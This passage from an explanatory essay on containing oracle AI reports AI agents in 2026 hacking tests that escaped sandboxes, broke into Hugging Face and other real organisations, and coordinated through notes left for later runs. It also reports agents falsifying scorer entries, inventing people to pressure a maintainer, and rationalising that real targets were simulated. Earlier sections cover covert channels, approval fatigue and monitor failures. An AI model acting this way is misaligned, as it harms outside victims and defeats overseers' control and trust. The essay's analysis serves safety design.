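Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours, but can refuse release for any reason or for none. The AI player cannot use real bribes or threats against the person playing the gatekeeper, and gets no credit for tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released. The AI player also decides the results of tests within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and both players treat it as real. Neither player may reveal what happened in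 the chat unless both agree.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. In total, he was released in three of his five games. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 more games and won many but not all of them. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports further wins and proposes new rules to fix faults in Yudkowsky's.

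These games are weak evidence about how often a real guard would give in, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five gatekeepers had approached him, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three releases would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He has never published the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether his arguments would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might have given in because a famous win would make people take AI risk seriously, and that argument would not help a real oracle.

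They are better evidence against the stronger claim that no conversation could persuade someone who had resolved not to release an AI. Some of Yudkowsky's critics said they could not imagine any words that would persuade them. If the reports are honest, three people with money at stake changed their minds during a text conversation, and one such case is enough to refute the claim.

In a real case from 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's language model LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient, though the model probably didn't intend to convince him. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recounts that he made confidential information about LaMDA public, invited a lawyer to represent it and lost his job. He didn't release LaMDA, but he acted on its behalf against his employer's wishes. The case shows that well-informed testers can be vulnerable,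 though we can't infer much from one tester about how many are.

Yudkowsky's rules give one gatekeeper sole power over release, but a laboratory can easily require several to agree. If three gatekeepers each have a 60% chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, all three will give in only about 22% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same argument would persuade them all. It helps to include someone who has never talked to the oracle, and to delay any release so that the others have time to think away from the oracle.

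### What controlled trials have measured

Researchers have since measured persuasion by language models in much larger experiments with published methods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after conversations averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

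Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions by about 10 points. This was more than the change from reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The 200-word message may matter more to the laboratory than the conversation. The message moved opinions by about 7 points, so a rule that bans conversation but allows a paragraph of prose would remove only about a third of the effect. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers can encode a 200-word message, but the engineers would have to decode it before it could persuade anyone.

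Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they filled their messages with checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. This supports asking an oracle for short, specific answers, which leave room for very few claims. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point, so current models gain little from tailoring their messages. More effective tailoring might let an oracle persuade a familiar operator with a shorter message.

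Fact-checking would have caught only some of the persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A message can influence people by making many claims, even if all of them are true.

These figures are averages for opinions that participants could change without consequence. Nobody can convert a ten-point shift on a political question into the probability that a trained guard will open a box. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the oracle's situation by testing what people did when a wrong answer cost them money.

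Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with an adviser, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the adviser argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Human advisers earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew their adviser might be an AI and might not be helpful.

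| Adviser | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human advisers, who had a financial reason to succeed. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the model had no significant advantage overall, but it deceived people more effectively than the human advisers in the first study had.

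Claude's advantage over the human advisers started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who had confidently held to the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People trusted Claude less after catching it in a lie, which is a good reason to check an oracle's answers and tell its users about the failures.

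But these advisers argued for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, so users had many chances to catch them. An oracle waiting for a better opportunity would give its users no false answers to catch until the one that mattered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a first lie after ten thousand correct answers, and they might well be easier to fool.

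The laboratory can also choose questions that leave little room for influence. Suppose the engineers intend to test two heat treatments and have no reason to prefer either. They can safely ask which to test first, because they could have made the same choice by tossing a coin. A correct answer saves time, and if the answer is wrong, they only test the better treatment second. They lose this protection if they skip the second test after the first goes well.

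### When the best advice is to give the adviser more power

An oracle could argue for more access without trying to manipulate anyone. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines people asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so for many goals the best plan is to turn it into an agent that pursues the goal directly.

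The plan could weaken the tool's restrictions without making this explicit. For example, it could involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or arranging work so that people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

Suppose the director asks the oracle how the laboratory could test the most alloys next year. Engineers running the furnace by hand manage 20 tests a week, but the oracle could run it day and night and manage 100. An honest answer would then be to connect the oracle to the furnace, and a check would confirm that the plan works, but the connection would also remove the restriction on the oracle.

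Readers of the post objected that a tool with a limited task would do it and stop, just as Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan might still turn it into an agent. That seems right for open-ended planning, but it hardly applies to a question about whether an alloy cracks, because the answer contains no plan. The tool would also need enough information about itself to treat its own abilities as a resource, and a narrow model of alloys would lack that information. One participant complained that the argument concerned completely undefined systems, and a defender of the argument conceded that nobody yet knew how far the simple example generalises.

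The argument gives operators a reason to ask specific questions and to leave decisions about access out of them. If a plan would give the oracle new tools or permissions, the laboratory should treat it as a request for wider access and have people decide on it separately, without asking the oracle whether to agree.

Another reader asked how anyone could stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time.

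### Approving without reading

AI agents offer a way to study this, because many ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command that might change something. This restriction works only if the user pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and it uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

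A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

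Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits earlier research on warnings in general, which found, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout.

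People also become more willing to let an agent work unsupervised as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Users also interrupted more often as they gained experience, rising from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

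*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. The rise in interruptions favours Anthropic's view, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. However, interrupting helps only if somebody is watching and can still undo the damage, and it would come too late if an oracle had already sent a message to the outside world.

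Some approval requests don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads the request carefully could miss the danger.

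Claude Code users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently do review some things. It may work better to ask people about a few important decisions than about hundreds of small ones. The laboratory could also, as in Anthropic's experiment, occasionally insert a harmless request that looks unacceptable, to see whether anyone refuses it.

Anthropic's remedy is *auto mode*, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The human testers stopped only six that it had missed, so adding their judgement would have raised that share by about half a percentage point. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewing model sees, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. This restricts the channel between the two models for the same reason that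 the laboratory limits its oracle to two lamps.

In an earlier test, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which would include opening an oracle's box. If the oracle and its reviewer come from the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

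### Small breaches that become routine

Suppose the oracle's answers are limited to 50 words, and an engineer allows 60 because a list did not fit. Nothing bad happens, and a month later most answers are over the limit and new staff assume it is only a guideline. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. The damage came to seem acceptable because the shuttles kept coming back, until a seal failed and seven people died.

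The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. By the same calculation as for the oracle, the 24 earlier flights without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the risk per flight was below about 12%. People who have watched 24 successful flights are likely to feel that the risk is much lower.

Permission settings can similarly loosen over time. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one allowing any Python program to run. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

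*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. A user who is tired of approving Python programs may not realise that always allowing them permits nearly everything else too. These figures show that exceptions spread, but not why. Users may have relaxed their rules because nothing went wrong, as Vaughan's account would suggest, or because they valued convenience from the start.

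A barrier that doesn't depend on anyone's attention is less exposed to this drift. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests by 84%. The protection depends on how well the sandbox is configured, and somebody can still add exceptions.

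Operators could also write their rules before they start a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review, and notes that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. Expiry dates on permissions would help. If the laboratory's exception for 60-word answers ended after a week, somebody would have to ask for it again and give a reason. The laboratory could also record every breach, including harmless ones, and investigate when the number rises.

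### Following an adviser that stays in the box

The laboratory might keep every barrier in place and still lose control to the oracle. Sotala describes an AI that remains contained while people do whatever it recommends, because they lack the time, ability or confidence to check its advice. As its reputation grows, people find it harder to challenge. Sotala mentions robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, giving the robot its own gun would change little.

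Fear of blame can have the same effect even if people have doubts. Sotala cites an observation by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can hold them responsible for mistakes. Suppose an engineer thinks the oracle is wrong with probability $q$. Following bad advice costs the engineer a penalty $b$, and wrongly overruling good advice costs $B$. Someone who wants to minimise the expected penalty will overrule the oracle only if:

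$$q > \frac{B}{B + b}$$

If the penalty for wrongly overruling the oracle is nine times the penalty for wrongly following it, the engineer needs to be more than 90% sure that the oracle is wrong before overruling it. With equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. The laboratory can therefore make its staff more willing to challenge the oracle by not punishing reasonable disagreement, even if they learn nothing new about alloys.

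Dependence also weakens the other remedies. Random checks work best on questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. If the engineers stop designing alloys and only carry out the oracle's designs, each year fewer of them will be able to check its work. The oracle might also become so important that nobody dares to switch it off, whatever it does. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises this danger for the economy as a whole.

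Following an oracle's advice without checking it is a problem even if the oracle is honest, because it can still be wrong and people will carry out its mistakes. But an oracle is there to give advice that people follow, and a laboratory would gain nothing by overruling it at random. It is reasonable to follow a reliable oracle most of the time on questions where errors are visible and easy to reverse. This is much harder to defend for decisions about the oracle's own access, or for plans whose consequences nobody else in the laboratory can work out.

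To keep the ability to refuse, the laboratory could have engineers write down their own answer before they see the oracle's, at least for a random sample of questions. This would preserve their skills and show how often they change their minds after seeing its answer. The laboratory could also switch the oracle off for a week each year and keep working. The director would lose some output that week but would learn which parts of the laboratory can no longer manage without the oracle.

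## Whether boxes hold in theory and in practice

Even a laboratory that resists pressure to widen access depends on its box working as the engineers believe. Computer scientists studied a version of this problem decades before anyone analysed oracles. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, for example to calculate a tax bill. The customer wants the program to return its result without passing anything to anyone else.

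### Covert channels

Lampson listed ways the program could still leak the data. It could save a file for its owner to collect later, send a message to another program, or hide a few bits in the amount of its invoice. If the customer blocks all of these, the program can still alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called such a path a *covert channel*, one that nobody intended to carry information at all.

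The materials laboratory's oracle would have a covert channel if its power consumption depended on what it was computing and somebody could read the meter. If the oracle could make its consumption high or low each second, it could send 86,400 bits a day, or about 1,800 words of ordinary text. Its two lamps carry four bits a day if the engineers ask four questions, so the engineers could control the lamps perfectly and still leave open a channel with more than 20,000 times the capacity.

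Lampson proposed making the program's visible effects follow a pattern set in advance, even if that meant slowing the program down or adding pointless work. The laboratory could do this by running its machine at constant power. Where such measures are impractical, he suggested limiting how many bits a covert channel can carry. Both remedies work only for channels that someone has identified.

A covert channel also needs a receiver, because a pattern on a meter has no effect unless something decodes it. Lampson worried about a program whose owner had an accomplice elsewhere on the machine. An oracle may have no accomplice, but a later run of the same oracle could serve as the receiver if it can see some trace of what the earlier run did.

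Lampson's problem also leaves out the oracle's most obvious escape route, its answers, because his program may tell its customer anything. Even a perfect solution would not protect the engineers from those answers.

### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that there is a mathematical limit to containment. Suppose somebody had written a program called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. Now take an arbitrary program $T$ with an input $y$, and build a new program $Q$ that first runs $T$ on $y$ in isolation and then, if $T$ ever finishes, does something harmful. By construction:

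$$Q \text{ causes harm} \iff T \text{ finishes on input } y$$

We could therefore use Harm to determine whether any given program ever finishes, by having it examine the corresponding $Q$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case (the undecidability of the *halting problem*), so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, and a laboratory needs to check just one. Mathematicians prove particular statements all the time, even though no program can decide whether any given mathematical statement has a proof. Similarly, someone may be able to prove that a particular program never sends anything to the network.

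A checker could also reject every program that it cannot prove harmless, and so never approve a harmful one. Turing's result implies that such a checker must reject some harmless programs too, so the laboratory would lose some usefulness but no safety. Engineers can also set a time limit, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour.

A box can work without anyone predicting what the AI inside it will do. The two lamps limit the oracle to one bit per answer whatever it computes. The theorem counts against plans to screen every program an AI might write, which is a serious problem for operators who ask an oracle for code, but it does not count against physically confining the AI.

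The bigger obstacle in practice is that nobody has a precise definition of harm or a way to prove much about a model with trillions of weights. That would still be true if the halting problem were decidable.

### The case for a strong box

Defenders of boxing can point out that the builders choose the hardware, the walls and the questions before the system runs, and can leave out anything they don't understand. Even a very intelligent system needs some physical means of affecting the outside world, and the builders can remove those means one by one.

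Covert channels are the weak point of this argument, because the builders may overlook one. The best answer is Christiano's encrypted box, which aims to make whatever leaks through such channels useless rather than to close them.

If someone detected an effect of the encrypted AI on the outside world, they could use that effect to distinguish the AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. Unlike Lampson's remedies, this guarantee therefore covers channels that nobody has thought of.

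The security of a cryptographic box rests on assumptions, however, which Christiano sets out in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. The first working scheme, by Craig Gentry, is secure only if a certain problem about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which nobody had proved. Testing this assumption on a superintelligent AI would be dangerous, since the AI might find a method that mathematicians had missed.

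The secret key is another weakness. A machine has to use it to decrypt the result, and that computation may give off signals from which a powerful enough AI could recover the key. Christiano suggested decrypting the result on a quantum computer, in addition to destroying the key.

One commenter objected that the AI might create extraordinary people in its mind, and that the operators might then open the box for those people's sake. Cryptography cannot prevent this. Christiano replied that the danger exists as soon as somebody has the AI's code, whether or not anyone boxes it. The commenter is right that the operators know what is in the box, but that is no reason to prefer a weaker box.

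The encrypted box gives good reason to think strong containment is possible in principle. But the box is very slow, and the companies that tested dangerous models in 2026 relied on much lighter barriers.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of how well models could hack. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the versions customers use.

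OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access but was allowed to fetch software packages from an internal store. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the store and used it to get online. Between July 10 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

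Misconfiguration explains part of this. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials for the store, and OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them unsolvable tasks. But the agents still had to do original research to get past a real barrier.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, and on July 20 its staff realised that their own agents were probably the intruders. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

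OpenAI's staff had seen warnings much earlier.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Left notes for one another in the store and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the notes and the forbidden access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
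| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7–9 | Started a new message board and found another way online | Resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Regained administrator control using material left by earlier agents | Stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

Eight weeks passed between the first of these warnings and the last. In early July the responders closed the flaw they had found, but they treated each event as a fault to repair, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

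### Notes left for later runs

The message board is the best evidence so far of how one use of a system can affect the next. It began on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. Each agent ran in a separate environment, but the store remained after they had all finished.

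This is the first leak on Lampson's list, a file that somebody else collects later. After OpenAI restricted what agents could do in the store, the agents wrote their messages into folder names. That is closer to a covert channel, because nobody intended folder names to carry conversations. Other agents were looking in the same place, so the messages also had a receiver, which a boxed oracle may lack.

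Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*, which relies on Bloomberg's report of a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, says the agents left one another notes for months. OpenAI's dates indicate about two months, with interruptions and different runs at the beginning and end. Later groups of agents picked up a habit and some useful leftovers from earlier ones, but no single agent was carrying out a plan the whole time.

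Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the busiest week. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task in order to learn something useful to the others.

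Those volunteers resemble a genie that dies so that later genies can win, and Christiano thought no genie would do that. But their sacrifice was often small, because agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and some volunteers already believed they could no longer earn a passing score. The agents also persuaded one another in writing, so the episode isn't evidence that runs can coordinate without communicating.

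OpenAI also mentions that the research model behind much of the July activity was trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. The model may have learned during that training to look for such channels, though nobody has shown that it did. A laboratory that discovers a leak during training therefore cannot assume that closing it returns the model to its earlier state.

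The materials laboratory would face a small version of this problem if its oracle could read the engineers' notebook. The notebook contains the oracle's earlier answers, so it would carry messages from past runs to future ones despite every reset. To make a reset complete, the engineers have to clear everything the oracle can both influence and read.

### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company, so there were three victims. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

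The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic uses them to judge a model's hacking ability before release, and an outside partner, Irregular, had built these. The lack of an internet connection was supposed to contain Claude, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

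Misconfiguration therefore explains Claude's escape much better than the one in OpenAI's case, because Claude did not have to break through anything. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

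An advance check of the models' behaviour could easily have missed this. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six. Trying to open a web page from inside the test machine would have revealed the fault in a minute.

Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since Claude had said in its reasoning that everything it encountered was part of a simulation. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company withdrew that judgement because it had put too much trust in what the models said they believed. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes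 the models' conduct as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It also tested its monitors on the three original incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. An AI gatekeeper can evidently be persuaded by an argument that was not addressed to it, which supports Anthropic's practice of hiding an agent's explanations from the model that reviews its commands.

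### The open connection at the UK institute

The third organisation was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that barrier held, although no agent tried to break it. But AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

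In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it started, when a general monitoring system flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

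Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left messages on a public website offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This happened at a different institution from the one with the package store.

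AISI accepted the risk of an open connection when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. An operator can thus widen access in effect without changing any permissions, because a more capable system can do more with the same ones. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each test. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

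The models' conduct gives it good reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

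Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on the day AISI published its report, including one in which a model had broken into a real website.

### What carries over to an oracle

These systems were agents, not oracles. They had command lines, many hours to work, and tasks that rewarded breaking into things, while the materials laboratory's oracle has only two lamps. As far as anyone can tell, the agents also didn't want freedom for its own sake. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents were preoccupied with getting a passing score. The incidents therefore offer little support for the assumption that an oracle would value release above everything else.

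These cases are also weaker evidence about strong boxes than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's barrier was missing, and AISI had chosen not to have one. Only OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that was in place, and they used an opening that was there because they needed software. An oracle that answers questions about alloys may not need such an opening.

Not every attempt, though, came from a test that asked for hacking. The first OpenAI agent that tried to get online through the store, on May 8, was filling in a spreadsheet. It needed documents it could not reach, and it looked for a way around the obstacle. An oracle rewarded for answering a question it could not answer might have the same reason to look for a workaround, if there were anything in its box to try.

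The automatic scorer is a particular concern for the Counterfactual Oracle, which is safe only if the oracle cannot influence how the scorer marks an unread answer. OpenAI's agents worked hard to deceive their scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the agents never found a way to rewrite existing entries. These agents had tools that an oracle would lack, but designers can no longer treat an attack on the scorer as purely theoretical.

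The human failures would be almost the same with an oracle. Anthropic and its partner both believed that the test machines were offline, but neither had checked every path. Engineers at the laboratory could just as easily believe that a locked room has no network connection after a contractor has installed a wireless thermostat. They should try to connect to the outside from inside the room before each session and after any maintenance.

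OpenAI's staff saw an alarm, found the cause and let the test continue. A laboratory under pressure to deliver results would be tempted to do the same if the power meter showed a strange pattern. The laboratory could decide beforehand to stop the machine whenever an unexplained signal crosses the barrier, and to restart it only after somebody outside the project has explained the signal. This would interrupt work often if false alarms were common, but a yes-or-no oracle should produce far fewer of them than thousands of agents installing software.

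The laboratory would have one advantage over all three organisations, because so little output would leave the room that a person could inspect all of it. Anthropic, by contrast, needed an AI to read the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged.

### Who can check the accounts

Most of what the public knows about the two companies' incidents comes from the companies. It is hard to believe that the central events were a stunt to advertise powerful products, which Out-Law, a legal news service, reports some commentators suspected of the whole affair. Hugging Face detected the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and AISI has no model to sell. It is harder to tell whether the companies have correctly explained why their models behaved as they did, and whether they have found every case.

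METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was limited. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but that proved too short, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms would fail in a more serious case.

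OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many already had a way to generate the required answer and feared that the scorer would disqualify them for how they got it. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

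Redaction can leave readers with conclusions they cannot test. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a separate subject from containment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to avoid helping other AI developers. Companies have legitimate secrets, and details of a break-in can help the next attacker. But without the redacted evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's cooperation.

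For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed in September to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The arrangement proved useful before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic found the transcripts its first review had missed, and with them the fourth incident, while gathering files for METR.
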